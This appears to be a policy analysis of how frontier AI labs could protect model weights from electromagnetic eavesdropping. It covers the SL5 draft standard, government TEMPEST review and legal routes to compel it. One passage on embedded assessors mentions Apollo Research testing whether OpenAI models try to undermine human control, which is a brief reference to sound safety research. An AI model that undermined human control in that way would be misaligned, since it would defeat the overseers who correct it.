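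Each lab sets the capability threshold above which a model becomes a "covered model" that needs this protection. The standard best suits a lab's most advanced unreleased model, because if a commercial model crossed the threshold, the lab would have to either take it offline or leave the copies in its public data centers outside the standard.

### What the draft requires

All equipment on the protected network must be in a Red Zone, an area where a lab may store or process protected information. Areas with no network path to that information are Black Zones. The systems that use the weights directly run in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that are each contained in a single facility.

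Researchers can connect to the network from an office in a city such as San Francisco, but the office must then be a Red Zone too. Offices may need emanation protection more than data halls do. Neighbors may rent the floors above and below, and in the attack scenario from the research on graphics chips, the eavesdropper walks down an office corridor. Thiergart said in her talk that some of a lab's most valuable research secrets are only a few lines of code. An eavesdropper would have to capture far less data to steal those than to steal billions of weights.

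The drafters based Red Zones on Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the standard for sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where agencies and contractors handle intelligence material. The SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* and its *Security Architecture Overview* include these measures against emanations and cable tapping:

- The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier. The draft bans windows unless a safety code requires them, and those windows must stay shut and block radio and optical signals.
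- Radio shielding keeps signals inside the zone.
- Dedicated power conditioning stops an eavesdropper from learning about the computers through the power line.
- All equipment uses wired connections, with no wireless devices.
- Systems that process covered models sit in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106, an NSA specification for shielded enclosures.
- Cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the lab has encrypted the traffic.

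The draft also selects PE-19(1), which NIST's own baselines leave out.

Other requirements from ICD 705 deal with intruders. Each entrance needs interlocking double doors, and motion sensors must cover the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the material in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if they leave it in the open. Server racks do not fit in these containers, so the 5-minute limit would presumably apply to a data hall.

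The draft calls for labs to follow only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705, which depends on whether a lab wants only to prevent theft of weights and encryption keys or also to guard against sabotage and theft of research ideas. The draft does not list which requirements belong in each subset. Soundproofing, for example, probably matters much less in a server hall than in a room where researchers discuss their ideas. A lab would have to decide for itself which requirements apply, or wait for the AI-specific additions to ICD 705 that the draft says may be necessary.

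### Company officials in government roles

ICD 705 was written for government secrets, so the SL5 standard makes three substitutions. One replaces classified information with "SL5-protected information", meaning covered models and secrets. This removes the obstacle that keeps unclassified weights out of the government's own process. But a private document cannot give an agency any new duty or power, so the lab has to carry out the process alone.

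Under the draft standard, the company's chief security officer or site security manager replaces the government accrediting official, who decides whether a room is fit to use. In a government project, a CTTA helps that official with emanations. According to the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME 2024), the CTTA reviews the designs, works with the accrediting official throughout and gives final direction on any TEMPEST measures the room requires. The draft's TEMPEST provisions do not assign the CTTA's role to anyone.

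Under ODNI's *ICD 705*, an intelligence agency can use a SCIF that another agency has accredited if the room met the uniform requirements without a waiver. Agencies would presumably not accept a room that only the lab had accredited, so a lab that later won intelligence work would need a government official to assess the room from the beginning.

A company-run clearance called SenL-5 replaces government security clearances. It is the top tier of a five-level vetting system, and its holders can enter a Red Zone unescorted but only in pairs. A CTTA inspecting the building would need an escort. Thiergart said in her talk that the system is separate because government clearances take too long for the AI industry and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens.

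### Problems with the design

The draft requires TEMPEST countermeasures in Red Zones "per" TEMPEST/1-92. Engineers could use that test method to measure what a server radiates, but not to design a wall. The draft also cites the Defense Department's emanations clause, which is about equipment too, so it may mistakenly apply a rule for accredited computers to buildings.

NSA 94-106 would be a better fit for a shielded room, but the draft applies it only to racks. The draft's references also omit CNSS Instruction 7000, the government's instruction on countermeasures for facilities, probably because it is Confidential and readers of a public standard could not open it.

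Under the draft SL5 standard, a lab could follow every instruction it was able to read and still not know whether it had met PE-19(1), because that control depends on policies that are partly restricted. The draft links to a copy of TEMPEST/1-92 on a private website, but the public text lacks the emission limits.

A lab could hire a retired CTTA as a consultant, who would know how reviews work and could spot an unfiltered power line or a badly placed duct. But the consultant could not lawfully share classified information about what foreign services can intercept, so the lab would have to guess how much shielding it needs.

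The draft also requires shielding and power conditioning in every Red Zone, while the government decides case by case whether to require them. Under the draft, a data hall in the middle of a large fenced campus needs the same basic measures as an office beside a public corridor.

This is defensible as far as the threat is concerned. The standard is for organizations that are top-priority targets of a powerful state, so the threat would nearly always be assessed as serious. A lab that cannot see threat intelligence also has no safe basis for leaving a measure out. But neither reason explains why the lab should ignore distance, which it can measure itself.

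The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* includes how to classify Red Zones into TEMPEST zones. If the task force adopted the government's practice of sorting facilities by the controlled space around them, a remote hall might need less work than a city office. *Open Questions* also includes whether racks must weaken signals by the full amount specified in NSA 94-106 or whether less attenuation would be enough. If each rack blocked nearly all signals, adding metal shielding to the room's walls would do little more to protect the weights, although it would still protect screens and other equipment outside the racks.

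Self-accreditation is the weakest part of the design. A chief security officer who rejects a data hall could delay a training run on which the company has spent heavily, and the officer's own boss may want the hall open. The SL5 standard asks whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation, but does not answer.

Outside testing would solve part of this. A commercial testing laboratory can measure how much a metal room weakens radio signals without seeing any classified document, and the AI company could publish the result or show it to its insurers and board. The test would confirm that the room met a chosen level of signal reduction, but not that the level was high enough or that the company had shielded the right rooms.

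Nobody can enforce the standard either. A lab that adopts it can grant itself exceptions or drop the requirements when they become inconvenient, unless it has promised someone else that it will comply. An agency could create that obligation by writing parts of the overlay into a contract, but it would first have to replace the reference to TEMPEST/1-92 with a test that applies to buildings.

### The drafters' answers

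Thiergart and colleagues defend the early and demanding requirements mainly by arguing that a lab cannot add a shielded hall at short notice and has to plan the building years ahead. The draft therefore tells labs to design TEMPEST measures into construction as far as practicable.

The defense industry's experience supports them on timing. In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence required all SCIFs and special access program facilities in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026), a guest article by a facilities security manager at Honeywell Aerospace, describes companies spending most of 2025 just deciding which rooms to keep and where to invest. It also mentions costly materials, skilled labor and parts with long delivery times. Labs that want Red Zones by 2028 or 2029 would probably compete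 with these companies for specialist builders.

Long lead times are a good reason to consider emanations early, but they don't by themselves justify shielding everything. The Air Force also starts early, but with an assessment. A lab with no access to a CTTA could choose a site with plenty of controlled space, keep power and cooling lines few and easy to filter, and leave room in the design for shielding. That would preserve the option to shield later, which the task force cares about, without committing the lab to shielding everything.

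The SL5 standard also says that some of its requirements only approximate what governments can do, and that private companies may ultimately need government involvement to meet it. It is most specific about staff vetting, for which it suggests classified contracts, information sharing or new legal authority. It does not suggest the same for TEMPEST, although the case looks at least as strong, because a lab can interview its own employees but cannot produce its own classified threat assessment.

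Thiergart's general advice in 2025 was to reuse government capacity where possible and build new systems only where necessary. Emanation review seems a good candidate for reuse, because one official could inspect a site and recommend measures without the lab's whole research staff needing government clearances. Nevo goes further in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposing a national effort to reach Level 5. Either approach would need an agreement that gave government reviewers a reason to visit.

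### Revisions and adoption

The task force updated the web edition of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) on June 4, 2026. It is still version 0.1, with the same TEMPEST wording and the same open questions about zones, racks and self-certification. No later revision appears to be public as of early December.

Thiergart was on the program to present the overlay at NIST's July workshop on AI data centers, in a session that also included a RAND talk on a standard for Level 3. The session brought the work to the people writing federal guidance, but the draft that NIST published a few days later still left out emanations.

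No lab appears to have publicly committed to the standard's physical requirements, and the leading labs may not yet be secure enough for such a commitment to mean much. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. But in an August risk report, Anthropic had said that its current safeguards did not cover state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could defend against them.

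If that is right, a foreign intelligence service probably has easier ways to steal weights than collecting radio signals outside a data hall. A security chief with a limited budget would have good reason to fix the network first. But a hall due to open in 2029 must be designed well before then, when network security may still look more urgent.

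## Voluntary agreements between labs and government

A lab that doesn't want to rely on its own security chief's judgment could invite a government reviewer. An invited official doesn't need legal power to enter, but the agency still needs a lawful reason to use staff time there and an agreement setting out the terms. No agency appears to have announced an agreement to review emanations at a commercial AI site.

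### Cooperative research agreements

The best-defined option is a cooperative research and development agreement under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can provide a company with staff, services and equipment, "with or without reimbursement", but not money. The company can contribute money, staff or property. A TEMPEST visit could therefore be free to the company, but the company would have to pay for any shielding.

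The work has to be a specified research or development effort that fits the federal laboratory's mission. A routine inspection probably doesn't qualify, but a measurement project could. The published long-range experiments used consumer graphics cards, so a study of a working hall of AI servers would answer a real research question. The AI lab would also learn about its own building.

Many agencies could take part, because the definition of a laboratory covers facilities that contractors run for the government, including nuclear weapons plants. The NSA has also signed agreements of this kind. The statute doesn't let anyone inspect a company's premises, so the agreement would have to name the halls reviewers could enter.

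These agreements can move quickly. An agency head who wants the option to reject or change one must act within 30 days, and an agency has 30 days to act on a proposal from a contractor-run laboratory. The federal laboratory can also use the company's money to hire people outside the agency's usual staffing limits. That would help if reviewers were scarce, although a new hire would need years of experience to qualify as a CTTA.

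The lab would give up some intellectual property. The government normally gets a free license to use inventions made under the agreement, even those the lab's employees make alone. A lab might accept that in exchange for a better shielded rack, but it should keep chip designs and training methods out of the project.

### Other transactions

The Defense Department can pay a company through flexible deals called "other transactions," which it can't do through a cooperative research agreement. It can use them for research under 10 U.S.C. 4021 and for prototypes under section 4022, the authority it used for its 2025 agreement with OpenAI.

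A shielded AI hall could be a prototype if the department expected to use the design itself. The department could then pay for some of the construction and make a CTTA's review one of the milestones. A review of an existing commercial campus would be much harder to describe as a prototype, because a prototype project must be directly relevant to military effectiveness. Depending on who takes part, the company may also have to cover at least a third of the project's cost.

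The prototype statute gives Congress's auditors access to a company's records on many agreements above $5 million, but only to check the accounts. The agreement itself would have to give the government the right to enter the data center and test for emanations. The usual emanations clause wouldn't apply automatically either, so the parties would need to write their own terms on testing, repairs and disputes.

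### Whether staff need clearances to hear the results

A voluntary agreement can still fall under the clearance rules. If the lab's engineers had to read classified threat reports to do their part, the agreement would be a classified contract under the definition in the eCFR. The lab would then need a facility clearance, and the agreement would lose its main advantage.

The reviewer could avoid this by withholding the classified reasoning and giving the lab only a list of work to do. "Fit filters to these four power lines" tells an engineer what to do without revealing what a foreign service can intercept. *TEMPEST Low Emission Controlled Design* (Gabrielson, 2002), a private consultant's training course, offers some precedent. It says that design techniques are Secret when combined with the reason for using them in a particular component, but that schematics giving no specific reason are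 not classified.

The agency would have to confirm that this also works for a building, because a list of the building's weak points might be sensitive enough to classify. The lab would be spending money on advice it couldn't fully check, though one or two executives cleared through the Homeland Security program for infrastructure companies might be able to hear the reasoning on its behalf.

### What the CAISI agreements cover

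Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 with the part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

The three newer agreements date from May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after a model's release, along with research on AI capabilities and security. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do.

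NIST does not mention physical security in the announcement, and the agreements do not appear to be public. Testing a model normally requires access to the model, not to the building where the lab keeps its weights. There is no sign that CAISI can inspect a data center under any of the five agreements.

The CAISI agreements could still be a good starting point for TEMPEST review. CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government for testing and best practices. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. A lab could ask for an addendum under which CAISI handles the paperwork and another agency sends a CTTA. The agencies would need to settle who pays, since the announcement doesn't cover costs.

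CAISI may not have much capacity to organize this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. A lab could reasonably be unsure who would read a report on its buildings.

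### What the NSA could offer

The NSA knows far more about emanations than CAISI does. According to Gabrielson, the 1988 national policy made the agency responsible for supplying threat data and training to the government's TEMPEST specialists. In 2023 the NSA set up an AI Security Center to help protect AI systems. But the NSA's authority covers national security systems, and neither the agency nor the center has a general power to inspect a private company's unclassified systems.

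The NSA offers free cybersecurity services to companies that have defense contracts or hold non-public Defense Department information. These services include threat intelligence, blocking of malicious web addresses, and scans for weaknesses visible from the internet. The labs with defense contracts probably qualify. Companies outside the defense industry mostly get published guidance, and the NSA does not appear to advertise emanation reviews to either group.

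Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, brought the NSA into closer contact with the labs. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) includes two relevant programs. In one, the Treasury, with help from the NSA and others, runs a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can cooperate on finding and fixing software flaws. The clearinghouse has no role in inspecting buildings.

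The order also includes a voluntary framework for testing models. The director of the NSA decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The order rules out using its section on this framework to create a mandatory license for new models.

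The framework covers models and not the sites that hold them, but the government could offer an emanation review to any lab whose model it designates. Once the NSA has decided that a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, it has good reason to care whether a foreign service can steal the weights. The order's stated policy also includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and hardening private systems. The government would still need to find the staff and money, because the order provides no funds for site visits.

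Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House had gone over its AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. The framework may already include something on physical security.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the arrangement for having the NSA director both set the standard and judge models against it. It proposes adding outside assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from the developers. Their engineers could also take the measurements for an emanation review, and a CTTA would then validate the result.

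### The Industrial TEMPEST Program

The government has persuaded companies to work on emanations voluntarily before. The Industrial TEMPEST Program began in 1975 and encouraged manufacturers to develop protected equipment that agencies could buy in a competitive market. Gabrielson describes the product endorsement process as of 2002. A company signed a memorandum of understanding and submitted a proposal for a particular product. If the agency liked the proposal, the two sides signed a further agreement. The company then developed the product, and the agency evaluated it and added it to a list of endorsed products.

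The agreement was a "no cost contract", so the company paid for development with no guarantee of sales. The company also had to follow the industrial security rules, because the design and test information for each product was classified. A lab that signed a similar agreement would need a clearance.

Government laboratories kept testing listed products, and the program removed a product from the list if its manufacturer did not fix a fault within three months. Manufacturers also needed written approval for every engineering change, followed by a new test. An AI lab that replaces its servers almost every year would find it very hard to follow the rule on engineering changes.

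Manufacturers accepted these terms because they wanted to sell to the government. When the 1988 policy tied countermeasures more closely to the threat, many sites in the United States needed little or no protection, and sales fell sharply. A review of its data center would not give a lab a new product to sell, so the lab would need some other reward, such as an advantage in bidding for defense work or cheaper insurance against theft.

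### What labs have accepted from embedded assessors

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside researchers work inside their companies to assess the safety of their models. Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports.

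OpenAI followed in November with four groups. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and secure on-site workspace.

The visits by outside evaluators are fairly short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. A government reviewer should probably ask for the same right, because readers would otherwise not know which data halls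 the reviewer never saw.

None of these assignments appears to cover buildings or emanations, but they show that labs will let outsiders into sensitive parts of the company even when no law requires it. An emanation review would in some ways require less access, because the reviewer needs floor plans, cable routes and equipment lists but doesn't need to read the source code or copy the weights.

Publication would be more complicated for an emanation review because the government would be withholding information from the lab, in addition to the lab redacting its own secrets from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* offers a partial model. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR had read five passages that were missing from the public version, and it tried to point out where nonpublic evidence had influenced its conclusions. A CTTA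 could similarly send the lab an unclassified letter that marks which recommendations rest on classified threat data and which depend only on the building.

### Objections to a voluntary review

A lab could accept a review and then ignore the findings. To reduce this risk, the agreement could require the lab to answer each recommendation in writing within, say, 60 days, with any refusal signed by a senior person at the lab.

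On September 29, 2026, executives from six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord with President Trump on AI safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it calls for independent outside audits and a board committee to make sure the company fixes problems. The reported terms concern the behavior of models and don't include physical security. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, so they could add emanation reviews without waiting for a regulator, and each lab's board could follow up on the findings. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

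A lab could also withdraw, or agree to less than it first promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting program much more restrictive. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the program but argued that it falls short of the pledge.

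A lab's withdrawal from a voluntary agreement matters less for an emanation review than for continuous monitoring of models. If the lab withdraws after installing the filters, it keeps their protection but loses the repeat reviews.

A lab's lawyers may worry about a TEMPEST review's written findings. If a foreign service stole the weights, investors or customers could sue and cite the report as evidence that the lab had been warned about an unfiltered power line. The trade-secret protections in the cooperative research statute limit what the government can disclose, but they wouldn't necessarily stop a court from ordering the lab to hand over its own copy. Asking for oral findings instead would be a poor solution, because engineers need precise instructions.

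This objection is strongest for a lab that doesn't intend to act on the advice. A lab that fixes the problems has a dated record that it took reasonable care, and a finding that a site needs no countermeasures would help even more in court. If the lab can't afford all the work at once, it could agree on an order of priority with the reviewer and record the reasons.

Officials would also learn some trade secrets, such as how many chips a hall contains and how much power a training run uses. The law protects these secrets fairly well. The cooperative research statute bars disclosure of a company's confidential commercial information, and a federal employee who reveals trade secrets without authorization can go to prison. The agency can also shield research results from public records requests for up to five years, or up to 30 in some cases.

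Those rules protect against leaks better than against the government's own use of the information. The Defense Department is a customer of several labs and has fought one of them in court. A lab could fear that a report on its weak points would reach a contracting officer or support a decision to exclude it as a supply-chain risk. The agreement should limit use of the findings to security advice and name the offices that may read them. Without those terms, Anthropic in particular would have good reason to refuse a Defense Department reviewer.

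A lab could give these private promises more weight by publicly committing to have a CTTA review every new hall that holds frontier weights. It could later publish the date of each review and whether the lab had finished the recommended work. If the lab broke that commitment, the Federal Trade Commission might treat the statement as deceptive. The lab should leave out the names of the halls and the measures it installed, since an eavesdropper could use a list of unfinished work to choose a target.

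## Classifying the weights or requiring review by statute

A lab can refuse or leave a voluntary agreement. The government could remove that choice by classifying the weights, which would bring them under rules that already provide for emanation review, or by passing a law that requires review of unclassified sites. Officials have no clear power to classify a privately trained model, and Congress has not passed such a law.

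### The test in Executive Order 13526

The US government classifies most of its secrets under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Section 1.1 of the order, which the U.S. Code reproduces, sets four conditions, and information has to meet all of them:

- An official with original classification authority, the power to classify information for the first time, makes the decision.
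- The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone else produce it, or controls it.
- The information fits a category in section 1.4, such as military plans, intelligence methods, or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official has reason to expect that disclosure could damage national security, and can describe the damage.

The weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks would probably meet the third and fourth conditions, but privately trained weights fail the second. The word "control" does little to change that, because the order defines it as the originating agency's power to regulate access to information. A lab originates its own weights, so an agency that runs a licensed copy on a military network controls that copy but not the information as a whole.

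A president could delete the ownership condition without Congress, because it is part of an executive order. Officials could then mark a lab's weights Secret, but a lab with no contract could ignore the marking unless a statute required it to comply. The order's implementing directives bind agencies, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and a company normally takes on classification duties by signing a contract.

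### Contracts, funding and shares

An agency can meet the ownership condition most simply by commissioning the model. If a lab contracts to train a model for the Defense Department, it produces the weights for the government, and the department can classify them from the first checkpoint. This would not cover the general model that the lab had already trained for its customers.

The government could also buy the existing weights and license them back to the lab. That would meet the condition, but the lab would be selling its main asset, and the price could be enormous. A grant would cost much less but give the government a much weaker claim to the weights, because a recipient usually keeps ownership of what it develops.

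Buying shares in a lab would not make its weights government information, because a shareholder owns part of a company and not the company's property. The Defense Department has tried partial ownership in mining. In July 2025, the rare earths company MP Materials announced that the department would buy $400 million of its preferred stock and become its largest shareholder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). With a similar stake in a lab, the department would still need a separate agreement that gave it ownership of the weights or authority over who could use them. Even authority over access might not count as "control" under the order's definition, because the lab would still have originated the weights.

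### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act covers information regardless of who owns it, including private information. Its Restricted Data category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of nuclear material such as enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed it from the category. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if no official has seen it.

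The Energy Department's rules in 10 C.F.R. Subpart B apply to anyone who might generate Restricted Data, with or without a clearance. The department has used its power to classify private work, and in 2001 it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed.

Restricted Data concerns nuclear technology, so it does not cover a general model's weights merely because they are valuable or dangerous. The weights of a model trained on Restricted Data might be covered, because they could contain that data. It is harder to decide whether the category covers a model that learned only from public text but can explain how to build a nuclear bomb.

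*AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, argues that a developer would very likely be liable if its model produced such an explanation, even from public sources. The paper relies on *United States v. Progressive*, a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on it, and a temporary order against one magazine article is weak support for treating an entire model as a nuclear secret.

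Even if the argument succeeded, it might not lead to an emanation review. If a lab were serving Restricted Data to the public, stopping that would be more urgent than controlling stray radio signals. The Energy Department would presumably tell the lab to block the answers or remove the nuclear knowledge, and the weights would then fall outside the category again.

### Patent secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private work, but only when an inventor applies for a patent. The patent office shows applications that might affect national security to the Defense Department and other agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it for as long as an agency says secrecy is still needed. An inventor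 who violates an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

A lab can avoid the act by not applying for a patent. Labs keep weights as trade secrets, which require no application, and a patent on a training method would not include the weights the method produced. A secrecy order on the method could stop the lab from publishing it, but would not cover the weights or give anyone a reason to inspect the data center.

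A law on weights could borrow the act's provision that lets an inventor claim compensation for damage caused by a secrecy order. A lab that lost its customers because the government classified its model would have a far larger claim than an inventor, and Congress might prefer a narrower rule if it had to fund such claims.

Both laws cover private information because Congress specifically extended them to it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of limits on AI research, treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research but argues that Congress would have to grant the authority. An agency could not create a category like Restricted Data for frontier weights on its own.

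### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the government its strongest existing power to compel private companies, because it lets the president direct them in the name of national defense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates the act's powers by how far they go. Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders, which is routine. Under the same title, the president can force a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

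A government lawyer could argue that a shielded data hall is one of those conditions, but the argument has several weak points. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and no lab appears to sell access to a model kept in a TEMPEST-reviewed building. Rozenshtein adds that courts are skeptical when agencies claim vast powers from unclear statutes, and that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. An order to rebuild a private training campus would be far from priority access.

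The act's information-gathering power in Title VII is a better fit. In October 2023, President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to require developers of the most powerful models to report who owned and held the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and the developers' training plans and test results. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, wrote in January 2024 that the companies were about to begin reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

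A new order could revive the reports and add questions about emanations. It could also provide for inspections of a company's premises, which the same power covers. The government must first define an inspection's purpose and establish that no agency already has adequate data. Since there seems to be no public or government record of how far AI servers' signals carry from a commercial hall, a survey by CTTAs might well meet both conditions. Such a survey would be the closest thing in current law to a compulsory emanation review of an unclassified site.

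The survey would still have to serve the administration of the act, and a lab could argue in court that it does not. The power also covers only gathering information, so inspectors could find an unfiltered power line but could not order the lab to filter it. The maximum fine for refusing to cooperate is $10,000, which is very small for a frontier lab, although refusal can also bring a prison sentence.

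These powers may soon expire. *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text for a stopgap spending law, moved their end date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has usually renewed the act, but let it lapse for a time in late 2025.

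A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill by mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared emergency or disaster. That would make an order to shield data halls even less likely. The bill would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000. It would also bar the government from using the act to acquire 15 percent or more of a company, so a large stake in a lab would need another legal basis.

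The Pentagon's record suggests that it sees the act mainly as leverage. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Anthropic's model on the department's terms. Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favor of the supply-chain designation. Protecting Anthropic's weights does not seem to have come up.

### Bills on securing weights

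The most developed bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its security duty applies to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

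The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require these developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". An outside auditor would check every year whether they were following it. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary mentions neither physical security nor emanations.

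As under the defense framework, a lab could argue that eavesdropping with an antenna is not a cybersecurity problem. But the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for the plans within 180 days. Each plan would have to explain how the developer adopts widely accepted practices. If NIST's final guidance on AI data centers recommended emanation reviews, the under secretary would have good grounds to require them. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also includes risk from how a developer stores a model, which supports reading the security duty broadly.

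The bill has not become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

Other proposals come at security from different directions:

- A Senate bill of 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights to an Energy Department testing program on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* calls these obligations "unusually muscular". The department would then have its own copy to protect, but the bill does not appear to have advanced.
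- A House AI bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would have the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, examine the security measures protecting model weights. Auditors could ask about emanations, though they would need specialists to judge the answers.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from June, would require some developers to report to the Commerce Department. A report would come only after a theft.
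- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to take emergency action against dangerous systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). That power concerns what a model does, and a stolen copy would be beyond its reach.

None of these proposals appears to mention emanations. The defense authorization framework covers physical security but applies only to companies that have agreements with the department.

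CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the state and international AI rules it examined require security measures, such as protecting weights against unauthorized access. In a future bill, a duty to prevent "unauthorized access" or "theft by any means" would cover eavesdropping far more clearly than a duty of "cybersecurity".

### What classification would do to a lab

If Congress made frontier weights classified, a lab could let people handle them only if they had a security clearance and needed access for their work. That would exclude nearly all of the lab's foreign researchers. The lab would have to move them to other work, and some would presumably leave for companies abroad.

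Serving customers would be difficult too. The lab would have to run the model on authorized systems, and every answer to a member of the public would pass from a classified computer to the open internet. An agency could declare the answers unclassified in advance, but it would have to accept the risk that competitors could use them to train an imitation of the model. The lab would also have to recover its weights from any cloud company that lacked cleared sites and staff.

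Classifying the weights would affect the lab's ordinary work. Training produces many checkpoints, and researchers make smaller or specialized versions of a model, so someone would have to decide whether each one is classified. An engineer could no longer debug a training run from home.

Emanation review would be a small part of all this. The lab could lose staff and customers to get a review that recommended no work on the building.

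A statute could require TEMPEST review without classifying anything. US nuclear law offers a model in Safeguards Information, a category that includes unclassified details of how nuclear power plants protect themselves against attack. The law requires private plant operators to protect this information. Their employees need a background check and a reason to see it, but not a security clearance.

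A law on model weights could define which models it covers, require a review of each site that holds them, and give a named agency the right to enter it. The law would also have to authorize CTTAs to work on unclassified private systems, fund enough of them, and let a lab appeal countermeasures it considers excessive.

### Whether to compel

The main argument for a statute is that theft harms people who have no say in a lab's security budget. A foreign intelligence service could use stolen weights against American networks or companies, while the lab's own losses might be modest if its customers stayed. Each lab therefore has reason to spend less on protection than would be best for the country.

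A legal requirement would also keep a careless lab from gaining an advantage. A lab that delays a new data hall for six months while a CTTA inspects the design may fall behind a rival that skips the inspection. If every lab had to wait, the careful one would lose much less. Some labs may accept federal rules for reasons like this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026.

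Uniform duties have their own drawback, because sites differ. A duty to undergo review would accommodate those differences better than a duty to shield, but it could still delay work badly if there were too few reviewers. Foreign labs would not face that delay, which is a serious objection if their models are only months behind.

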